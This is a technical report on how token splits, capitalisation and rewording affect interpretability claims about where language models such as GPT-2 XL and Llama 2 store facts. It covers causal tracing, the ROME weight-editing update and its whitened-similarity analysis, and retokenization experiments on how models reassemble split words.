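# How Token Splitting, Casing and Phrasing Affect Claims about Where Language Models Compute Facts and Behaviours

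## How text becomes tokens and how researchers locate a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of such a network do, often report that a model computes some fact or behaviour at a particular place inside it. For example, they might report that the model retrieves the city where the Space Needle stands in its middle layers, or that whether it refuses a request depends on one direction in its internal vectors. Other researchers then use such reports to edit or try to erase the fact at that place, or to push the model's behaviour one way or another ("steering").

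The search for such a place starts from a prompt. The same content could have been written in capitals, with a typing error or in a different sentence, or the model's input could have been split into different pieces. These features are the content's *surface form*. If the place that a method finds depends on the surface form, an edit there may work for the wording that the researchers tested but fail for others. Most of the evidence comes from small open models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, because anyone can inspect and alter their internals. These models are far smaller than the ones that leading companies now sell.

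### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, according to Cohen's introductory *LLM breakdown 1/6*. Many tokenizers build their lists by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats these steps tens of thousands of times. Where the text is cut therefore depends on frequency and not directly on meaning. GPT-2, for example, has a token for "th" but none for "tq".

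A space usually belongs to the token that follows it, so a word at the very start of a text can get a different number from the same word in mid-sentence. Capitals change the number too. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, give a real name as an example:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| PlayStation, after a space | PlayStation |
| PlayStation, with no space before it | Play + Station |
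| PLAYSTATION, after a space | PLAY + ST + ATION |

A human reader sees one name three times, but the model receives six different numbers, none shared between rows. Newer tokenizers behave the same way. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3 encodes "Running" as one token and "RUNNING" as two, RUN and NING.

The model has to learn any connection between these forms in training. Kaushal and Mahowald trained small classifiers to tell, from a token's vector alone, whether the token contains a given letter. With vectors from GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, the classifiers scored 93.7 out of 100 on the F1 measure, which balances misses against false alarms. With random vectors they scored about 48. So GPT-J's vectors carry information about spelling, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it recalls a fact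 about PlayStation. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributes much of language models' odd behaviour to tokenization.

The list of tokens also contains short pieces and single characters, so almost any string has several valid splits. The split the tokenizer produces by default is called the *canonical tokenization*. A researcher can instead give the model another valid split of the same string, which is called *retokenization*.

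### Inside the model

The model turns each token number into a vector, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 of them. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward block, or *MLP*, then works on each position separately. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

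$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Because the layers only ever add, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, one can break the final prediction down into the contributions of individual components. That is what makes a search for locations possible at all.

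In GPT-style models, each position can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the computation at "Play" cannot depend on whether "Station" or "ground" comes next. The last token of a name is therefore the earliest position where the model can represent the whole name, and the model must combine the name's pieces there, a process called detokenization. A name that is a single token does not need this step.

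Many researchers think of the MLP as a lookup table. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this idea, in which the activity in the middle of the MLP serves as a *key* that identifies the subject, and the MLP's second weight matrix maps that key to a *value*, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

### Causal tracing

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which internal state matters for an answer. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of this called *causal tracing* in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, usually known as the ROME paper. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

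The prompt has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The first four name the subject, the thing the fact is about. The *last subject token* is the fragment "le".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the activations at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they use the same prompt but add random noise to the vectors of the four subject tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, enough to destroy most of the information about which building the prompt names. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show that for a very similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

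The restoration run starts from the same noisy vectors. At one position and layer, the researchers replace the damaged activation with the clean one they saved, then let the rest of the computation proceed. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that one activation carried enough information about the Space Needle to restore the answer. They repeat the run for every combination of position and layer. With seven tokens and 48 layers, this produces a map of 336 cells, each coloured by how much of the answer it restores.

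Two quantities summarise the map. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ in the corrupted run with state $h$ restored, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

The total effect is how much damage there was to undo, and the indirect effect is how much of it one state undoes.

Restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result at a layer near the middle. A peak at layer 17 on such a map therefore represents a band from about layer 13 to layer 22. Hase and colleagues use a default band of five layers. A difference of a few layers between the peaks on two such maps can easily be smaller than the band behind either peak.

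### The claim that middle MLPs hold facts

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two regions of the map stood out, the last prompt token in the late layers and the last subject token in the middle layers. The first was expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. At the last subject token, restoring one residual-stream state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect. Restoring bands of MLPs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring bands of attention blocks recovered only 1.6.

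To test the role of the MLPs more directly, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the last subject token while holding the MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted condition. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, though restoring one in higher layers still did. The MLPs between those layers had evidently turned a representation of the subject's name into information about the subject.

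From this they proposed that a middle-layer MLP takes in a vector identifying the subject and outputs stored properties of that subject, which attention in the high layers then copies to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis places a fact in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token, and it specifies the token much more precisely than the layer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, so a finding that the best layer varies within the middle range does not by itself contradict them.

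Meng and colleagues also changed facts by rewriting the weights of a single MLP, a method called ROME, and took its success as support for the hypothesis. But Hase and colleagues later found that the layer identified by tracing does little to predict which layer is best to edit.

The general pattern also appeared in other models, from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), with peaks at different layers. In GPT-J, early attention at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) think the model is probably using this attention to recognise a name that spans several tokens and combine them into one unit.

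The appendix to the ROME paper shows that individual facts did not all follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was the first word, "Windows". Recalling that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo did not depend on "Electric". "Madame" seemed to matter most in recalling where Madame de Montesson died. But for "NTFS", a file system whose name the tokenizer splits into pieces, the last letter was decisive, as the hypothesis predicts.

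The aggregate numbers also show signs of this unevenness. When Meng and colleagues chose the best band of MLPs separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the average probability to 23.6%, close to the clean run's 27.0%. The best fixed location for all prompts reached only 15.0%. Part of that gap arises because picking maxima from noisy measurements inflates the result. The rest suggests that the effect peaks in different places for different facts, even before anyone rewords a prompt.

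### What "location" can mean

The ROME hypothesis specifies a type of component, a range of layers and a token position. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists other objects that researchers try to locate, including residual-stream states, attention heads, single neurons and feature directions. A claim may concern a layer, a position, a set of components that together carry out a task (a *circuit*), or a direction in activation space, which can appear at many layers and positions. This report calls all of these *sites*.

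Rewording a prompt can change one kind of location without changing another. If the Space Needle prompt becomes "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the token "le" moves from fourth place to seventh, but it is still the last subject token, and the same MLPs may still look up the fact. Saying that "the location moved" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether "location" means the token's place in the prompt, its place in the subject, or the MLPs that look up the fact.

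### Why a site can seem to move

Benz and colleagues traced the Space Needle fact in GPT-2 XL using more than one phrasing and got different layers. Researchers would have to rule out *confounds* before concluding from this that the fact has no fixed place. A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and could produce the result by itself. A new phrasing also changes the number of tokens, the distance from the subject to the end of the prompt, and how strongly the other words hint at the answer.

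Casing has the same problem. Dillitzer and colleagues tested 13 models and found that capitalising a phrase within lower-case text generally increases the attention weight on it, though the effect is smaller in models that reason at length before answering. But capitals often change the token split as well, as with RUN and NING, so the extra attention might come from the emphasis or from the unusual tokens.

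If the traces for two surface forms of a fact still peak at different sites after the experimenter has controlled for all this, there are four possible explanations. They have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to edit the model at those sites.

The model may use different components when the wording changes. It might recall a product's maker from the first word of the product's name under one wording and from the full name under another, or rely on attention heads instead of MLPs. The original claim about location would then be true only for the original wording. This is the worst case for erasing knowledge, because deleting the fact along one route leaves the other intact.

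The model may instead do the same computation in later layers. It may need a few more layers to assemble a name split into three pieces than a name in one, and it cannot look up the fact until the name is assembled. The map would then have the same shape but be shifted towards the later layers. However, each layer has its own weights, so a lookup five layers later uses different MLPs. This explanation therefore works only if several MLPs in the middle range can supply the fact. The conjecture of Meng and colleagues allows for that, as does their finding that no single MLP had much effect alone. An edit to one early layer might not work for the form of the name that takes longer to assemble, while an edit spread over several layers could work for both forms.

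An apparent change in where the model computes a fact may also be a measurement error. Causal tracing on a single prompt compares that prompt with itself, so the token positions always line up, but they may not line up between two different prompts. In the pair above, the fourth token is "le" in one prompt and "the" in the other, so an experimenter who matches tokens by number will compare the end of the name with an article. Averages can mislead in a similar way. If one set of prompts has more names like Windows Media Player and another has more like NTFS, the two average maps will peak at different tokens even though no individual fact has moved. Better alignment corrects these errors, and an edit made at the original site may still work well.

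Finally, the fact may still be stored at the same site, but the new input may fail to activate it. An MLP that works as a lookup table returns the right value only for an input close enough to the right key. If "PlayStation" is split in an unusual way, the vector that reaches the MLP may not match any stored key well. The trace then shows no effect at that layer, even though the weights there still hold the fact. One symptom is that the model answers the altered prompt worse than the original even before any edit. Patching tests this more directly. Researchers copy the vector for the name from the canonical run into the altered run, just before the MLP in question. If the right answer returns, and returns only when that MLP's output is allowed to change, the fact was still stored there and the altered input had failed to activate it.

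## Theory: why a weight edit depends on the wording it was computed from

An MLP that works as a lookup table returns part of a value when the vector for an unusual form of a name partly matches the key. For a fact that a researcher has written into the weights, we can calculate how large that part is, which shows how an edit computed for "Slovenia" can fail for "Republic of Slovenia" even if it was made in the right layer.

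### The MLP as a linear memory

In symbols, the MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, turns the key $k$ into the value $v = Wk$. ROME changes only $W$.

Meng and colleagues assume that training has in effect given the layer a long list of keys and the values that belong to them. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, they take $W$ to be the matrix that brings $WK$ as close as possible to $V$ in squared error. Such a matrix satisfies

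$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

The list is hypothetical. It would have far more keys than a key has dimensions, so the keys overlap and the match is only approximate. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a memory returns a weighted mixture of its existing values for any new key. A database, by contrast, returns nothing for a key it does not contain.

Some researchers treat each neuron as a separate key, so the number of keys is finite. Benz and colleagues note that ROME's version has infinitely many keys. Each casing, spelling and token split of a name can therefore have its own key, and an edit has to be computed from one of these keys.

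### How ROME computes an edit

Suppose a researcher wants GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. The first step is to choose the key $k_*$ under which to store the new fact. The researcher runs the model on several short random texts $x_j$, each followed by the subject $s$, reads the key at the last subject token each time, and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

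For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used ten random texts of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens, and read the keys at layer 18. Leaving out these texts lowered their overall benchmark score from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten texts of 50 tokens barely changed the score.

The average covers different text before the name but only one form of the name. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give the example of the browser Chrome, whose key comes from the token "rome". If a user types CHROME, that token does not occur in the input, and the average includes no key from the token that replaces it.

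The second step is to find the target value $v_*$, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. An optimiser searches for this vector using the same form of the name, without changing the weights. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

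The last step is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the list as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Solving it with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, a vector, gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the equation for the original $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is the ROME update:

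$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The added matrix has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the space of keys and writes a single direction into the output.

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary and overlap. Since the list $K$ is hypothetical, Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia articles. They sampled tokens of every kind, including those unrelated to names.

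### What another wording receives

If another form of the name produces the key $k$, the edited matrix returns

$$\hat W k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The first term is what the layer returned for $k$ before the edit. The second is the intended change, scaled by the fraction $s(k)$. The formula is exact because $W$ acts linearly on keys. The edit leaves the old value in place and adds a term to offset it, and this term is small where $s(k)$ is small.

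The fraction $s(k)$ is a *whitened similarity*. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao et al., 2024) derives the same coefficient to explain how a long series of edits damages unrelated facts. Whitening rescales the space of keys so that directions in which keys usually vary a lot count for less. Two keys can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still not share an edit. For example, suppose keys have two coordinates, the first typically of size 10 and the second of size 1. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so an edit made for one key has no effect on the other.

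Unlike a cosine, $s(k)$ depends on which of the two keys the researcher edits. Hu and colleagues' figures for the first layer of GPT-2 Small imply that an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 would pass 94% of its change on to Windows 8.1, while an edit to Windows 8.1 would pass 82% on to Mac OS X 10.1.

Words after the name cannot affect the key, because the computation at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of" therefore have the same key at "le". If an edit works for one and fails for the other, the cause lies later in the model. "You can find the Space Needle in" has a different key because the text before the name has changed. Spelling or splitting the name differently also changes the key.

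In the first layer, a key can depend entirely on the last token. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-J's first-layer keys had a similarity of 1.00 for Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. They attribute this to related knowledge, but the endings of the names are a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so its first MLP has no information about earlier tokens, and two names that end in the same token must have the same key. Honda S2000 and Windows 2000 scored only 0.13, though both end in "2000". The digits follow a letter in one name and a space in the other, so the tokenizer probably encodes them as different tokens. Researchers usually edit deeper layers, where attention has already combined the pieces of a name, so the last token should have less influence.

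The text before the name has a measurable effect in deeper layers too. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that ROME's released code uses the averaged key in some places and the key of the plain prompt in others. They wrote two versions, each using one kind of key throughout. On GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to 96% of paraphrased prompts with the averaged key and 89% with the plain key. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, where edits computed from averaged keys mostly fail on one-token names at the very start of a prompt unless the tester puts random text in front.

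Many later methods spread an edit over several layers. Park and colleagues explain that these methods compute one overall change and give each layer a share of it. Each layer still has its own key for the subject, so a new wording can weaken the edit at every layer.

### A worked example

A *logit* is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the old answer's logit is 3 higher than the new answer's, which makes the old answer about 20 times as probable. If the full edit shifts this difference by 6 in the new answer's favour, the new answer's logit is then 3 higher for the wording the researcher used.

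| Similarity $s(k)$ | Shift in logits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | new answer leads by 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | new answer leads by 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | tie |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | old answer leads by 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | old answer leads by 1.8 |

A wording with similarity 0.4 still produces the old answer, although the edit has removed most of that answer's lead. The break-even similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. For the new answer to be nine times as probable as the old one, it needs a lead of about 2.2 logits, which requires a similarity of about 0.87.

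A stronger edit with a full shift of 12 logits would lower the break-even point to 0.25, so the model would give the new answer for the wording at 0.4. But it would also give the new answer for any unrelated subject with a similarity above 0.25 whose correct answer led by the same 3 logits.

The example assumes that later layers respond linearly, so that 40% of the change in the vector produces 40% of the change in logits. Real models don't quite do this, because each later layer rescales its input and attention may shift its weight from one token to another. The optimiser also tests $v_*$ only at full strength, so it doesn't constrain the effect at 40%. Finally, the example assumes that both wordings start from the same lead of 3 logits, which may not be true.

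### Two requirements that pull against each other

Yan and colleagues turned this trade-off into two bounds on the unnormalised similarity $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$. An edit should reach every key $k_s$ that belongs to an equivalent wording and spare every unrelated key $k_o$:

$$k_s^\top C^{-1}k_* \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

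$$|k_o^\top C^{-1}k_*| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w\lVert w-w_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the old answer's lead before the edit, $\epsilon_2$ is the lead the new answer should have after the edit, and $\epsilon_3$ is the correct answer's lead on an unrelated prompt. The model uses the vectors $w$ to compute the logit of each possible answer. Attention uses the matrix $W_V$ to copy information from one position to another.

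The size of the new value, $\lVert v_*\rVert$, appears in both denominators. Doubling it halves both the similarity that an equivalent wording needs and the similarity that an unrelated subject can safely have. If some unrelated subject has a key closer to $k_*$ than an equivalent wording does, changing the strength of the edit will not separate them unless the unrelated fact has a much larger lead. When Yan and colleagues applied ROME to Llama 2 7B, the values were much larger after the edit than before.

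In Yan and colleagues' simplified model, only the lower bound is necessary for a successful edit, although they present both bounds as necessary. An edit fails below the lower bound even if $v_*$ points in the best possible direction. Unrelated keys are guaranteed to be unharmed if their similarity stays below the upper bound, but a key above it may also be unharmed, because $v_*$ may point in a direction that hardly affects that subject's answer.

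Both bounds also rest on the assumption that the edited layer influences the prediction only through a single attention layer. Yan and colleagues defend this as the most direct route, and one case from Benz and colleagues gives it some support. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that it placed Elon Musk's birth in Germany, and "Germany" was already the model's leading candidate at layer 24. In the unedited model, tokens related to South Africa did not reach the top ten until layer 39. An inserted value may well take a short route to the output, but this is one prompt, and Yan and colleagues edit layer 5 of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The later MLPs could amplify a weak edit or cancel a strong one. The bounds therefore apply to a simplified network and do not prove the similarity below which an edit fails in Llama 2.

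### How similar the keys are in Llama 2

To see whether real keys could meet the first requirement, Yan and colleagues took 100 examples from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset for testing edits that replace true facts with false ones. They altered the prompts in three ways. First, they had GPT-4o mini write ten rephrasings of each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". Second, they put the subject's tokens into ten random orders, so "Slovenia" might become "ia Sloven". Third, they added unrelated 512-token passages from Wikipedia. They then compared each key with the original subject's key, on a scale where the original scores 1.0 with itself.

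Rephrasing or shuffling the subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and sometimes to that of randomly chosen keys. Long unrelated context reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. In the worked example, prompts with rephrased or shuffled subjects would mostly still produce the old answer, while those with long context could produce either the old answer or the new one.

The result for rephrasings is the most serious because they should name the same thing, though a few may not, as GPT-4o mini wrote them from a one-line instruction. Shuffled tokens are weaker evidence because, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a shuffled name no longer has the same meaning. A different key for "ia Sloven" is therefore not a fault in the model. The study did not test retokenization, which, unlike shuffling, leaves the string unchanged.

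Yan and colleagues did not calculate the lower bound for Llama 2, so they could not check whether 0.4 falls below it. The edit results suggest that it often doesn't. ROME still produced the new answer for 90% of prompts with long context, about 61% of rephrased subjects and 13% of shuffled subjects, an order that agrees with the theory. But if most rephrased subjects have a similarity below 0.4 and most still give the new answer, either the usual break-even point is below 0.4 or later layers partly compensate for the low similarity.

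### Unrelated subjects with similar keys

For the second requirement, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects, leaving out passages that contained the subject's own token. Many subjects had close matches. The nearest match for Michael Jordan came from a passage about another basketball player, Kobe Bryant: "reach 10,000 career assists. Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it came from a passage ending in the Toyota Celica.

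Yan and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that an edit to Jordan would inevitably affect such passages. They report a raw score of 3,898.8 for the Jordan match without dividing it by Jordan's similarity to himself. If Jordan's own score were 4,000, Kobe would receive almost the whole edit, and if it were 40,000, about a tenth. The match is also at the token "Kobe", whereas on ROME's hypothesis the model looks up facts about Kobe Bryant at "Bryant". The nearest of 80 million keys is also weak evidence about a typical one. ROME left 96% of answers unchanged on the related facts that the study tested.

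Hu and colleagues measured normalised similarities between 128 facts in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Most similarities were close to zero, though a minority were high, and they clustered more tightly around zero in larger models of the same family. Edits to larger models may therefore affect unrelated subjects less. Hu and colleagues did not set out to compare different names for the same subject, so their results don't show whether size also helps edits carry over from one name to another.

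Researchers can also reduce the overlap by changing the key. Park and colleagues computed keys for 10,000 subjects and removed from each edit's key the directions those keys share most strongly. This protected unrelated facts much better than earlier methods. It mainly helps with the second requirement, because it isn't designed to bring the keys for "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" closer together.

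### A trained adapter for keys

Yan and colleagues approached the first requirement by adding a small network, an *adapter*, that alters keys before they reach $W$. A gate switches the adapter on or off for each token, and another part computes the change. They trained the adapter on half of the altered prompts for each subject, without using the new answer. The training pulled the keys from those prompts towards $k_*$ and penalised any movement of $k_*$ itself. They then tested the edits on both the training half and the other half.

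Here are the percentages of prompts on which Llama 2 7B gave the new answer, first without the adapter and then with it. EMMET is an editing method related to ROME.

| Edit and test | Prompts used in training | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, rephrased subject | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 |
| ROME, shuffled subject | 13.0 → 59.9 | 13.7 → 28.7 |
| EMMET, rephrased subject | 59.7 → 94.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 |
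| EMMET, shuffled subject | 16.3 → 82.7 | 16.5 → 42.5 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 66.4 points comes from EMMET on shuffled subjects that the adapter was trained on. On new shuffles, the gain was 26.0 points. The gains on new rephrasings, 12.9 points for ROME and 22.0 for EMMET, are a better guide to ordinary use.

The adapter reduced the share of related facts that stayed intact by at most 1.6 points on Llama 2, but from 92.5% to 76.4% on Qwen2 7B with EMMET. Moving more wordings towards $k_*$ had evidently moved some unrelated subjects as well, as one would expect if the two requirements conflict.

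By training the adapter, Yan and colleagues concede that the model's own keys do not reliably identify a subject. They had to supply examples of equivalent names because the keys at the edited layer did not encode the equivalence strongly enough for the edit to carry over from one name to another.

However, the adapter leaves the edit in place and sends more wordings to the same matrix $W$, and the new answer then appears more often. So at least some of the failures occurred because the altered name did not activate the inserted fact, which was still there. As for the original fact, if the unedited model places both "Slovenia" and the "Republic of Slovenia" in Europe, it can reach that answer from two quite different keys, perhaps through separate entries in $W$ or through other layers. An edit computed from one key may therefore leave the original answer reachable from the other.

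## Experiments that split the same word into different tokens

"Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" differ in their words as well as their tokens, so the distance between their keys doesn't show how much the token split alone matters. Retokenization isolates the effect of the split by changing the tokens while keeping the spelling and meaning the same. For example, "table" can enter Llama 2 7B as one token or as ta + ble.

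*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines the ideal of a *tokenization-invariant* model, which produces the same output for any two valid splits of a string.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, explain that retokenization is a cleaner test than a typing error because a typing error can move the token boundaries, remove a cue or change the meaning, and any of these could be why the model's answer changes. But retokenization also changes more than the token boundaries. The new split usually has more tokens, which pushes the rest of the prompt to later positions. The new sequence has also rarely or never appeared in the model's training data, because developers normally train on canonical tokenizations only.

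### Scoring how well a model reassembles a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used this design to find out where a model joins the pieces of a word. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer encodes as single tokens. They then ran the model on each word twice, once whole and once split, with no other text. Their measure, *canonicity*, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream at the whole word:

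$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\, h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Busigin and Pinter number Llama 2 7B's 32 layers from 0, so their "layer 1" is the model's second layer and their layer 30 is its second-to-last. They avoided the final layer because it reshapes the residual stream to predict the next token.

Two vectors can be similar without the model behaving similarly, so they also compared predictions. The model's top next-token prediction after the split word matched its top prediction after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth (0.65 on average).

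The word "advanced" illustrates low canonicity. When the input is ad + vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", almost exactly as it does after the whole word. When the input is advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet", so it has evidently treated the final "d" as the start of a new word. The model fails on this split even though most people would probably consider it the more natural one, since it separates the verb from its ending. Both splits have two tokens, so matching prompts by token count doesn't control for this difference.

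### Separating attention from the MLP

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired each high-canonicity split with a low-canonicity split that shared exactly one token with it.

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so the computation at that position starts from the same vector. Any later difference there must come from the first piece through attention. For "folder" and "food", attention at layer 1 delivers nearly the same vector in both runs (the average cosine similarity was 0.95), so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

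They then used activation patching, copying one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. If the run on err + or now ends with a representation close to that of "poor", the copied activation carried what the model needed to build "poor". With $c$ as the similarity to the successful run's word, the score is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

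For pairs that share a last token, copying the output of layer 1 attention closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. For pairs that share a first token, copying that attention output closed 1%, while copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The two 53% figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together.

The controls suggest that an arbitrary patch at this layer probably would not have had the same effect. Activations from unrelated words closed only 8% of the gap with the attention patch and 12% with the MLP patch. Busigin and Pinter also tried the attention patch on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to reassemble. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words. It also raised the share of failed splits whose top prediction matched that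 of the whole word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for successful splits.

Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 account for 39% of the gap. Their output at the last piece is only very slightly aligned with the whole word's vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.053. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on information about the first piece and that the MLP combines it with the last piece to produce the word.

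### Longer words need more layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with words split into as many as six tokens. They used pairs that differ only in the first token, which is the hardest case because information about that token has the furthest to travel. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The third token therefore added about three layers, and each further token added less than one on average.

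The position of the differing token matters, as does the number of tokens. Three-token pairs that differ only in the middle token reached 80% at layer 3.

The middle pieces also relay information about the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took a successful run on a five-token word and replaced all its middle positions with those from the failed run, and canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%. This drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing the positions one at a time, so the middle positions can partly compensate for one another. Causal tracing restores one token position at a time, so it may underestimate what the middle of a long name contributes.

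The depth varies much more between models than within Llama 2. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models, which differ in how they represent word order. GPT-2 and OPT learn a separate vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's vector. Llama 2 and GPT-J use rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance. The table gives the layer at which seven of the models reached 80%.

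| Model | Layers in model | Position encoding | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |

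Busigin and Pinter summarise the results as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions, but those ranges describe only two-token words. A four-token word takes until layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues located facts.

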